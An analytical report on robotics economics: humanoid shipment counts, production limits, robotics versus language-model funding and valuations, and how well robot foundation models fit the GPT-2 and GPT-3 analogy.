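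Each of these machines repeats one kind of job, so its maker can spread the cost of development and installation over a lot of work. People do the awkward parts. Robotaxi passengers, for example, get in and out by themselves. None of the machines is a humanoid, and Xia sees little reason to pay for legs when so much work in kitchens, warehouses and light manufacturing happens at a table or bench.

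A slower or more expensive robot can still be profitable if the human alternative costs enough. Rivière and Denain give the example of Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle that films pipes and cables. Its maker reports savings of up to 75% on some jobs that would otherwise need divers or remotely operated vehicles. In remote mines, where drivers are expensive to house and transport, Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks that run continuously with little supervision.

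### Who buys humanoids

Unitree makes money selling robots. Its prospectus reports 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) and an adjusted profit of 591 million yuan, which excludes a large charge for employee shares. Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan, or 52% of sales from its main business, and the company shipped more than 5,500 of them. These results show that people will pay for the robots, but they don't show whether the robots do enough work to be worth the price.

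Most of the humanoid money came from research and education. eWeek reports that these customers accounted for 73.6% of humanoid revenue, while RoboHorizon applies the same percentage to Unitree's whole revenue. The amounts suggest that eWeek is right. RoboHorizon also says that industrial use made up 9% and that actual manufacturing tasks brought in about $2 million. We can check this in three steps:

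1. An unofficial translation by saranormous (2026) shows that the detailed accounts in the March version of the prospectus end in September 2025, with revenue of 1.17 billion yuan for the first nine months. Humanoids made up about half, or 600 million yuan.
2. Nine percent of 600 million yuan is 54 million yuan, or about $8 million.
3. According to Live in the Future, reception and tour-guide work made up 50–70% of the industrial revenue. That leaves $2–4 million for manufacturing and inspection.

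Starting from the whole company's revenue would leave about $5–8 million, which fits less well, so the 73.6% most likely refers to humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. By the same figures, tour guides and receptionists brought in about 5% of humanoid revenue. Live in the Future's headline claim that Unitree makes 60% of its money from tour guides is therefore a large overestimate.

A university that buys a humanoid to study walking may get good value from it, but the robot isn't replacing labour. Most of these robots also weren't running the kind of model this comparison is about. Unitree says it had not put its own general-purpose robot models into its products on a large scale by the end of 2025. It also warns that demand for rented robots is cooling, and its revenue growth slowed from 333% in 2025 to 68% in the first quarter of 2026.

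Humanoid shipments are still growing quickly across the industry. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000 for all of 2025.

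Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, show where the robots went:

| Use | Share of shipments, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | over 60% |
| Guiding visitors and retail | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

Factories and warehouses received roughly 4,000 of the about 22,000 robots shipped. That is far more than a year earlier, and some of these robots have regular jobs. 杨 reports that AgiBot's wheeled G2 works on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, raised its 2026 delivery target for its Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But a delivery to a factory may be for a trial, and shipment counts don't measure how many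 hours the robots work or how often people have to intervene.

Other counts differ. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments at 19,100 for the same six months, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. That share may not conflict with Counterpoint's figures, because "commercial" can include performing on stage or greeting visitors. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Unitree, for example, excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total, while Counterpoint appears to include them.

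### How fast production could grow

If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, manufacturers would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how quickly they could. They started with production in 2025 and the trend since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Robot dogs and other four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
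| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

They don't trust the humanoid trend, because doubling production is much easier from a few hundred than from a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments for 2026, roughly in line with the trend or slightly below it.

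Denain and Rivière then looked at how production responded to sudden demand in the past. During the Second World War, US fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, which robot makers can't do, but robots that replace manual labour might attract even more money than a war.

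In China, a company with unlimited money could probably build a new factory in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months from breaking ground to trial production. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

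The tightest limit on parts is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and 2 million of the second:

*3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year*

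*2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year*

This assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, so the real ceiling is lower. Hands with many motors would lower it further. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful.

To combine these limits, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. They don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up production once enough capable ones exist.

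Even the production ceiling of 500,000 is about ten times the number of humanoids Counterpoint expects for 2026, so production limits don't explain why robots create so little value today. These limits would matter after a breakthrough, because better robots would take years to reach most workplaces.

The amount of work humanoid robots could do would depend on their speed. Three million of them, each running 5,000 hours a year at a quarter of human speed with a 95% success rate, would do the work of about 1.8 million full-time workers. At 80% of human speed, they would do the work of 5.7 million.

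## What investment levels show

Building humanoids by the million would cost far more than the revenue robots now generate, so investors would have to pay for the factories in advance. They already put tens of billions of dollars a year into robotics, but developers of language models raise several times as much, and most of the robotics money goes to drones, self-driving cars and other specialised machines.

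### How much money goes into robotics

The most widely quoted figure for robotics venture funding in 2025 is $40.7 billion, or 9% of all venture capital that year. It comes from CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026), which puts total venture funding at $469 billion. According to AI Info Trend's *How AI Took Over 2025 VC*, the robotics figure includes $14.8 billion for a minority stake in Scale AI, which sells training data, some of it for robots but most of it for other kinds of AI. Without that deal, the robotics total is about $26 billion.

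*Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), from the data company PitchBook, gives a similar total of $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals. That amount is twice the 2024 total and 5.5% of all venture funding. Defence is the largest category, at $8 billion, of which $6.2 billion went to drone makers. The total also includes surgical robots and Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace parts.

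F-Prime Capital's *State of Robotics* (2026) uses PitchBook's data but covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel, and puts 2025 funding at $20.4 billion. It also counts self-driving cars, which raised just $0.9 billion that year. Its most useful figures for comparing robots with language-model agents are those for humanoids and robot foundation models:

| Year | Funding for humanoids and robot foundation models |
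|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.1 billion |
| 2022 | $0.2 billion |
| 2023 | $0.3 billion |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $6.1 billion |

Even in 2025, less than a third of the money F-Prime counted went to these companies. Estimates for humanoids alone also vary. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* gives roughly $3 billion for 2025. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses a total from the data company Dealroom and reports that it is more than double the 2025 record, which implies a 2025 figure below $6 billion. Many companies build both humanoids and the models that run them, so one estimate may include a company that another leaves out.

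Totals for 2026 are much higher, and their definitions vary even more. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports F-Prime's latest count. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* uses Crunchbase data. AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026) uses the broadest definition.

| Period in 2026 | Sum | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
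| January to June | $47.4 billion | AsiaAI.FYI | Robots, self-driving vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation |
| January to September | $50.7 billion | F-Prime | Robots and self-driving vehicles |
| July to September | $9.9 billion | Crunchbase | Robotics startups worldwide |
| January to late November | nearly $12 billion | Dealroom | Humanoids |

Waymo raised $16 billion of F-Prime's total in a single round. The total appears to exclude China, although Faisal calls it global. Its figures for 2022 to 2024 are identical to the ones in F-Prime's earlier report, which left China out. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, so the world total is probably higher.

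### The comparison with language models

CB Insights counted both fields in 2025, which allows a comparison on equal terms. AI Info Trend, in *What the 2025 State of AI Report Reveals About Funding*, gives $93.1 billion for companies that develop large language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received $86.3 billion of it. Leaving Scale out of the robotics total,

*$93.1 billion ÷ $25.9 billion ≈ 3.6*

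This ratio understates the gap for general-purpose robots, because the lower sum includes drones and other specialised machines. Dividing by F-Prime's $6.1 billion instead gives a ratio of about 15, although this combines figures from two different counts and leaves out Chinese robot companies.

Single funding rounds differ even more. *Market snapshot* (2026) lists the largest rounds of early 2026, including $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Skild AI's $1.4 billion round in January was one of the year's largest in robotics, but OpenAI's was 87 times as big.

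Counts of AI funding are no more exact than counts of robotics funding. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) gives AI a much larger share than the 48% that CB Insights found. TechRound, citing Crunchbase, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and two other companies raised $84 billion in total, which is less than CB Insights counted for the first three alone. Another count could easily put the ratio at 3 or 4 instead of 3.6, but no plausible correction would make funding for the two fields equal.

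Such comparisons often include the much larger capital spending of big technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, based on the plans that Fortune listed in October and the highest figure each company gave. The ratio of this sum to venture funding means little, because capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and computers, whereas venture funding is what a company receives for its shares.

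Data centres also run search engines, online shops and cloud services. Robot developers rent computers in them to train their models, and GPT-6 Astra runs in one whenever it controls a robot arm. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and the robots inside them. Adding capital spending to venture funding would also count some money twice, because AI laboratories spend much of what they raise on renting computers, and the computers' owners can use that rent to build more data centres.

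Venture capital totals leave out what large companies spend on their own projects, including Tesla's humanoid robot, Amazon's Vulcan robot, the robot models of Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and Google's language models.

Nvidia's sales show what customers are spending now rather than what investors expect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Wall Street Journal figures of about $10 billion a year from "physical AI", out of roughly $303 billion in total. That is 3.3%, and it includes cars and drones as well as robots. The other $293 billion may include some spending by robot developers, because they also train models on ordinary data-centre chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects physical-AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade. Over a full ten years, that would be about 26% a year, which is slower than language-model companies have grown recently.

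### What investors pay for robot companies

A private company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by its latest sale of shares. The valuations of Figure and Physical Intelligence below, and the figures for the industrial robot maker FANUC, come from Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026). The figures for Skild come from Tutova, and those for the listed humanoid robot maker UBTECH come from F-Prime. The laboratories' valuations come from *Market snapshot*. The last column scales up revenue that covers less than a year to a full year.

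| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Valuation ÷ yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $39 billion (May 2026) | None to speak of | – |
| Physical Intelligence | $11 billion (June 2026) | None to speak of | – |
| Skild AI | over $14 billion (January 2026) | About $30 million in under six months of 2025 | about 230 |
| UBTECH | $8.2 billion (December 2025) | $210 million in a year | 39 |
| FANUC | about $36 billion | About $5.5 billion in a year | 6.5 |
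| OpenAI | $852 billion (early 2026) | $6.7 billion, April to June 2026 | 32 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion (early 2026) | $11.6 billion, April to June 2026 | 8 |

Anthropic's ratio looks low because its revenue more than doubled after the round. The ratio was about 20 based on revenue in the quarter when it raised the money, so investors paid roughly ten times as much per dollar of revenue for Skild as for Anthropic.

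Unitree already makes an adjusted profit from selling robots, and its 2025 revenue was about $250 million. If it were valued at 39 times its revenue, as UBTECH is, it would be worth nearly $10 billion, a quarter of Figure's valuation.

Activant estimates how much business Figure needs to be worth its current price:

1. If Figure sells shares to the public in 2028 or 2029, buyers might pay 15 times the coming year's revenue.
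2. At that ratio, a value of $39 billion requires revenue of $2.6 billion a year.
3. A robot that rents for $1,000 a month brings in $12,000 a year, so Figure would need about 217,000 robots in paid work.

Figure's factory had reached one robot an hour by June 2026. Building that many robots would take it about 25 years, even if it ran without a break and made 8,760 a year. Figure would therefore have to expand production greatly just to keep its present value, and expand it further to earn its investors the profit they presumably hope for.

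The result depends heavily on the rent. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries containers in factories and warehouses, models a subscription of roughly $8,500 a month. At that price, Figure would need only about 25,500 robots, or three years of production at the current rate. Beer discounts Agility's numbers because the company published them while preparing to go public. Agility also assumes that a robot can replace labour that costs about $30 an hour, so customers would pay $8,500 a month only for a robot that is fast and needs little help.

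Companies that sell only the model need less growth to justify their current valuations. Assuming a fee of $500 a month per robot, Activant estimates that their models would have to run on 2.7% to 6.2% of the world's roughly 5 million industrial robots, or 135,000 to 310,000 machines. Skild, which is further along commercially than most, had its model running on hundreds of robots in August.

### Do investors price the technical gap correctly?

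One reading of these sums is that investors understand the technology and put more money into language models because these can already do paid work, while robots can't yet do enough. The timing fits this fairly well. Funding for humanoids and robot foundation models was tiny until 2023, and rose after RT-2 and Physical Intelligence's first model showed that methods from language models could also work for robots.

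The high valuations don't contradict this reading, because investors are paying for a small chance of a very large business. Suppose Figure had a 5% chance of becoming as valuable as OpenAI and would otherwise be worth nothing:

*5% × $852 billion ≈ $43 billion*

An investor who thought Figure would almost certainly fail could still pay $39 billion for it if success would be valuable enough, ignoring any discount for the years of waiting. This explanation of the price is hard to test because almost any price is correct for some probability of success, and nobody can measure that probability.

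Funding is poor evidence that robots are close to being useful. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI now says it may still have been right about the products, but was wrong to expect investors to wait for one that customers wanted.

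Self-driving cars show how wrong investors can be about timing. Between 2016 and 2021, they put tens of billions of dollars into companies that seemed close to commercial service. Activant notes that General Motors' Cruise accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed, and Uber spent $2.5 billion before it sold its own project. Waymo did eventually make the technology work, but it took over a decade. Its 2026 funding round valued it at $126 billion. Most investors had backed the wrong company or expected results too soon.

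### Has a shortage of money held robots back?

Low investment may also be part of the reason robots lag, because it left them without the data and experiments they needed. Early figures give this some support. From 2021 to 2023, the humanoid and robot-model companies that F-Prime tracked raised a combined $0.6 billion. OpenAI alone raised $41 billion in 2025.

But $0.6 billion was enough to buy a lot of data. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for teleoperation, a tenth of it would have paid for 600,000 hours. Physical Intelligence's first model used about 10,000 hours. Large companies could also have paid for more data. Google recorded RT-2's demonstrations with 13 robots and could have afforded more, and OpenAI closed its first robotics team partly because robot data was scarce. These companies had no good evidence at the time that a hundred times as much data would produce a useful robot.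 Their caution probably slowed progress, but it was largely a response to the technical problem.

Since 2025, a lack of money has become a much weaker explanation for why robots create less economic value than language-model agents. The five leading Western developers of humanoids and robot models had raised about $4.6 billion by June 2026 and deployed fewer than 400 robots, or one for every $12 million raised. This ratio shows that companies raise money long before their robots do useful work, though it isn't the price of a robot, because most of the money was for research. Tesla had factories, suppliers and plenty of cash, and planned to make about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, but Activant reports that Tesla shipped around 150.

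Extra funding probably helped developers get some results sooner. GEN-1, Helix 2.5 and GR00T 2 all appeared in 2026, after funding for general-purpose robots had tripled in a year, and all three used very large collections of human data. But Nvidia could have paid for GR00T 2 at any time, and developers also had better base models by 2026. The extra funding hasn't solved the problems of reliability and speed.

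### Is robotics overvalued?

Activant thinks investors have probably already priced in its most optimistic forecast. The five companies were together worth more than $73 billion, while Activant's central forecast for the whole robotics market is $153 billion in sales in 2030. It also points out that Figure is worth more than the $38 billion Goldman Sachs expected the humanoid market to reach in 2035.

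This last comparison is less telling than it seems, because a market forecast describes one year's sales, while a valuation reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Goldman Sachs also made its forecast in early 2024, before most of the progress with robot foundation models. Activant favours companies that build specialised machines, so it has a reason to find humanoids expensive.

Valuations of similar companies provide better evidence. Agility's robot had moved more than 100,000 containers in a customer's warehouse, and the company went public through a merger that valued it at roughly $2.5 billion. Investors valued Figure at almost 16 times as much, although its record of paid work was no better. A difference this large must rest on their expectations about Figure's models and factory.

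Established robot makers are even cheaper relative to the size of their business. SoftBank agreed to buy ABB Robotics, one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, for $5.4 billion. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, reports that the Chinese authorities stopped the sale because they feared that robot data would go abroad and be used to train AI models. SoftBank also led the round that valued Skild, a three-year-old software company, at over $14 billion, more than twice what it had agreed to pay for ABB Robotics.

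Figure's $39 billion valuation also reflects the opinion of very few people, who bought $1 billion of shares, or 2.6% of the company. Sceptics have no easy way to bet against Figure, as thousands of traders can with a listed company such as FANUC.

Figure therefore looks overvalued unless its robots improve very quickly. There is less reason to think the whole field is overvalued. Physical Intelligence's valuation rose from $5.4 billion in November 2025 to $11 billion by June 2026 with almost no revenue, but a model that could run on hundreds of thousands of existing robots would justify it. Both companies' valuations also depend on specialised robotics companies owning the successful models, which became less certain in September 2026.

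### Funding after GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's robot results threatened the case for investing in robot-model companies more than the case for robots. An industry source told Huxiu that investors had valued companies in the field on the assumption that general models would struggle to take over robotics. If OpenAI's next model can control any robot, a startup's own model may be worth little, however useful robots become. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the Chinese world-model company 极佳视界, said in September that language-model companies might well swallow robotics companies, and that robotics companies had only one or two years to establish themselves.

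Huxiu reports that funding for Chinese companies in the field fell in September, and that investors had begun to ask whether a general model would replace the companies they were considering funding. But the market had started to cool before Astra could have had much effect. Regulators had become stricter about humanoid makers' plans to go public, and commercial progress had fallen behind valuations. Huxiu says Astra made already cautious investors more selective. One month's total is also a poor guide, because a few large deals can determine it and investors usually negotiate for weeks before announcing a deal.

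Worldwide figures show no collapse in investment. Crunchbase counted $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than double the $4.3 billion of a year earlier, and 45 robotics companies reached a valuation of $1 billion for the first time in 2026. But only the last four weeks of that quarter came after Astra's release. F-Prime expects about another $10 billion in the fourth quarter, a little less than the $11.6 billion average for the first three quarters, excluding Waymo's round. This is a forecast, so it can't show how investors reacted. Dealroom's total for humanoids runs to late November, but much of it may date from before September.

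Some of the money is moving to companies that already develop general models. OpenAI advertised many more robotics jobs in September, and ByteDance's model team has recently opened dozens. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* cited a Financial Times report that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot are also developing models for robots. Huxiu expects hardware makers and data suppliers to gain more from Astra than developers of robot models will, because a general model still needs a body and recordings of physical contact.

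If this shift continues, robotics funding will become harder to measure. When OpenAI trains its next general model partly on robot data, every count of investment will include the cost under language models, even if the training produces a better robot.

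## Does the comparison with GPT-2 hold?

The Information compared today's robots with GPT-2, and reported that roboticists have plenty of venture money and are working towards a "ChatGPT moment". The comparison is hopeful because ChatGPT came less than four years after GPT-2. But it only helps with forecasting if today's robots share the features that let language models improve so quickly.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

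OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given the start of a text, it could write a coherent page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

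GPT-2 also had some zero-shot ability, meaning it could do tasks it hadn't been trained for. On a test of working out what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to, it got 71% right. The previous record was 64%, and people get over 92%. Specialised systems still beat GPT-2 at translating, summarising and answering questions. OpenAI expected more data and computation to help, but this was only a hypothesis. The company had no product to sell, and it first released only a much smaller version of the model because it feared misuse such as spam and fake news.

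GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was 117 times as large as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could learn a task from examples in its prompt. Until then, developers had usually needed thousands of examples to fine-tune a model for each task. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with only an instruction, 68% with one example and 71% with more. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 and GPT-3 scored 85.

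GPT-3 still made things up and often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, improved it in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer.
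3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that the second model gave its answers higher scores.

The contractors preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2, to that same GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the model should use only the text provided, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained in much the same way, on a free chat page.

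### Where people place today's robots

Bayley Wang of the robotics startup PrismaX made the comparison with GPT-2 more than a year before The Information did. PrismaX's *Foundation Models in AI Robotics* (2025) likens Nvidia's first GR00T model to GPT-2 because the model could control several kinds of robot and would probably improve with more data and parameters. The model was not yet comparable to GPT-3, since it handled only tabletop tasks and needed fine-tuning for any real job.

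Others compare robots with even earlier language models. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* places robotics before S1 in the "BERT era". BERT was a 2018 Google model that developers had to fine-tune for each use. *Robot Foundation Models Are Not What I Was Expecting*, by an engineer at the software company SEP, equates the robot models of 2025 with the language models of 2018. The engineer had expected robot applications to be as easy to build as chatbots, but found that using the models still required fine-tuning and specialist knowledge.

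Paritosh Mohan was more optimistic, writing in August 2025 that robotics might be at the GPT-3 stage. Mohan cited Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as evidence that models were beginning to reason across text and images and adapt as they worked. But π0.5 often failed on its first try in unfamiliar homes, and Mohan thought a truly general-purpose robot was still a decade away.

After a robotics conference in August 2026, Kyle Getsiv concluded that specialised robots had already had their GPT-3 moment but general-purpose ones had not. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, and the drone company Zipline was completing a delivery every 30 seconds. Among general-purpose models, DYNA's second model had raised average success on 14 tasks from 20% to 53%, with one to two hours of further training per task. Getsiv is right about the commercial difference, but GPT-3 is an odd comparison for a robotaxi,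 which does one task very well, because GPT-3 stood out for its ability to do many unrelated tasks.

Some people think the decisive moment for robotics has come or soon will. Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of Skild AI, told Tutova that it is real but will arrive one deployment at a time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called it "just around the corner" in January 2025 and "nearly here" a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment*. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* quotes him as saying that it "is here". Huang gives no way to test any of these statements, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in them because it sells chips to nearly all of their likely audience.

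The article in OODA Loop takes the phrase literally. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and if Huang means adoption on that scale, the wait will be much longer. Gupta's version is easier to defend, but it describes gradual adoption by one factory after another, which is how industrial machines have always spread. That would be a commercial success, but it would not resemble ChatGPT's launch.

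These placements differ partly because people measure different things. The SEP engineer's placement is based on how much fine-tuning a robot needs, Gupta's on paying customers, and the OODA Loop article's on the number of users.

### Five tests of the comparison

The evidence that robot models improve with scale is stronger than it was for language models at the time of GPT-2, and closer to what existed for GPT-3. In 2019 OpenAI could only guess that a larger model would keep improving. By 2020 Brown and colleagues had trained eight models, the largest with 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and found mostly smooth gains. Robot developers now have similar results. Skild trained models on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose with the amount of data. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the error in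 predicting the next movement kept falling over more than eight months of training. However, Generalist also changed the model's design during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to more data and computation.

Skild's hundredfold range is ten times as wide as the range Sartor and Thompson found typical in 2024. It is still modest compared with the ranges for language models, but wide enough to justify spending more.

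Robot foundation models resemble GPT-2 in zero-shot ability. Skild tested a model that received only written instructions, as GPT-2 did. Even with 100,000 hours of training data, it got only 9% of the steps right in unfamiliar tasks. GPT-2 did about as badly at answering factual questions without task-specific training, scoring 4% on one well-known set. GR00T 2 did better, scoring 40% on tasks new to the test robot, but its training data may have included similar tasks.

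Robots do much better when only the place is new. Getsiv reports that Sunday Robotics achieved its 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in 31 unfamiliar homes, with nine types of garment and no adaptation to each home. This is strong evidence of generalisation to new places, although the company had trained the model to fold laundry. GPT-2 was similarly uneven. It set records at predicting text, the task it was trained on, but was weak at tasks further from that.

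GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this pattern, but it is a far more advanced language model than GPT-2 or GPT-3, so its zero-shot results are weak evidence of how far robot foundation models have come.

Robots most resemble GPT-3 in few-shot adaptation. Generalist points out that GPT-3 averaged about 45% with one example and up to 65% with around 100, while GEN-1.5 reached 59% after one demonstration. The percentages aren't comparable, since answering a trivia question and opening a jar are very different tasks, but the way of learning is the same. GEN-1.5 also reached 83%, but with a little fine-tuning, which GPT-3 did not need.

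Skild's S1 can attempt longer tasks. In one trial, someone recorded a video of potting a plant, and the robot began the job 11 minutes after the recording started. S1 also made pancakes and pour-over coffee from a single video of each, and some tasks took up to ten minutes. Skild estimates that one video was as useful as about 380 demonstrations used to fine-tune its comparison model. With 2,000 demonstrations, the comparison model overtook S1, reaching 86% compared with S1's 66%.

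The 66% is the success rate for individual steps, not for whole tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so the test could continue. A robot with that success rate would finish a 20-step job about once in 4,000 attempts, according to the earlier formula for long tasks. S1's real chances are better because it can sometimes correct its own mistakes, but the videos of finished tasks are little evidence of how often it finishes one without help.

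Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that a demonstration may suit robots better than words. A video shows where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, details that the instruction "Put away the groceries" leaves out. People without training in robotics can record one, which Paxton considers the essence of a GPT moment. Paxton also notes that GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt without special training, while developers usually have to train robot models to do so. Skild trained S1 this way. Generalist reports that the ability emerged in GEN-1.5 without such training, but GEN-1.5's tasks were much shorter, averaging about six seconds by Getsiv's account.

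More data is harder to get for robots than it was for GPT-2. At four characters per token, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to roughly 10 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, 30 times as many, and a typical leading model today trains on 15 trillion, 50 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI could move from GPT-2's dataset to GPT-3's within 15 months because people had already written the text.

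We can apply the same multiples to the 403,000 hours of human video behind GR00T 2, at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for recording people:

| Step | Hours of video | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | 403,000 | $12 million |
| 30 times as much (GPT-2 to GPT-3) | 12 million | $360 million |
| Another 50 times as much (GPT-3 to a current model) | 600 million | $18 billion |

A well-funded company could afford the first step. Getsiv mentions that the staffing company Instawork has 30,000 workers recording egocentric video, and they could collect 12 million hours in about ten working weeks. The second step would cost three times what investors put into Western humanoid and robot-model companies in 2025. Robots may not need the same multiples, but developers have to pay for each additional hour. In a Berkeley doctoral dissertation supervised by Ken Goldberg, Letian Fu likewise concludes that robots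 "do not yet benefit from the same scaling paradigm" as language models.

Sandesh Patnam, an investor writing in Smart Industry, thinks robotics can get around its shortage of data by pretraining on internet video, which already exists in huge amounts. Patnam says such models need 10 hours of demonstrations, compared with the 100,000 hours that VLAs supposedly need. This comparison is unfair, because the 10 hours come on top of the internet video, and Physical Intelligence's first VLA used only about 10,000 hours. Still, pretraining on internet video is the closest robotics has to OpenAI's position in 2019. Patnam concedes that turning a predicted video into movements quickly enough remains unsolved.

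The last test is whether a model is useful before it is reliable, and GPT-3 was. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that hundreds of applications used language models, at a time when 41% of GPT-3's answers on some tasks contained made-up information. In their sample of customers' requests, 46% were for generating text and 11% for brainstorming. A person who asks for ten slogans can use the best one and ignore the rest.

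Figure's Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its household trials, close to GPT-3's 41%, and it isn't ready for homes. A user can't keep the best of ten attempts to carry a glass, as they could with ten generated texts, because a dropped glass stays broken. A robot foundation model usually becomes useful only after a developer has made it reliable at a particular job. Generalist did this before it said that GEN-1 "crosses into production-level success rates" (quoted in Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). In this respect, robots that can attempt many tasks resemble GPT-2, which interested researchers but had few uses.

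Robot models earn money, which GPT-2 did not. Skild reached annualised revenue of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment and has more than 60 deployment partnerships, according to NVIDIA, which has invested in the company. Even if Skild's model ran on 1,000 robots, the revenue would be $100,000 per robot a year. That is more than many factory workers earn, so part of the money probably pays for equipment, installation or development. The revenue shows that customers want robots like these, but not that a general model can do a new job as soon as it is deployed.

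### Where the analogy breaks down

The comparison with GPT-2 roughly describes what robots can do now. It is less useful for predicting their progress, because some of the conditions that helped GPT-2's successors don't apply to robots, and robots have one advantage that GPT-2 lacked.

ChatGPT's first 100 million users already owned a phone or a computer. At the production rate expected for 2026, roughly 50,000 humanoids a year, manufacturers would need 2,000 years to supply 100 million. At 10 million a year, the upper end of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, they would still need a decade. Even if robot models improved suddenly, the economic effects would therefore be delayed by the time needed to build the robots.

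Human feedback is also harder to collect for robots. OpenAI's contractors could read several answers to the same prompt and rank them in a few minutes. Before anyone can compare several attempts at making a bed, a robot has to carry them out one at a time, and someone has to mess up the bed between attempts. This may be one reason robots are taking longer to become reliable than to become capable. A simulator or a model that scores videos could provide some of this feedback, if its results matched what happens on real robots.

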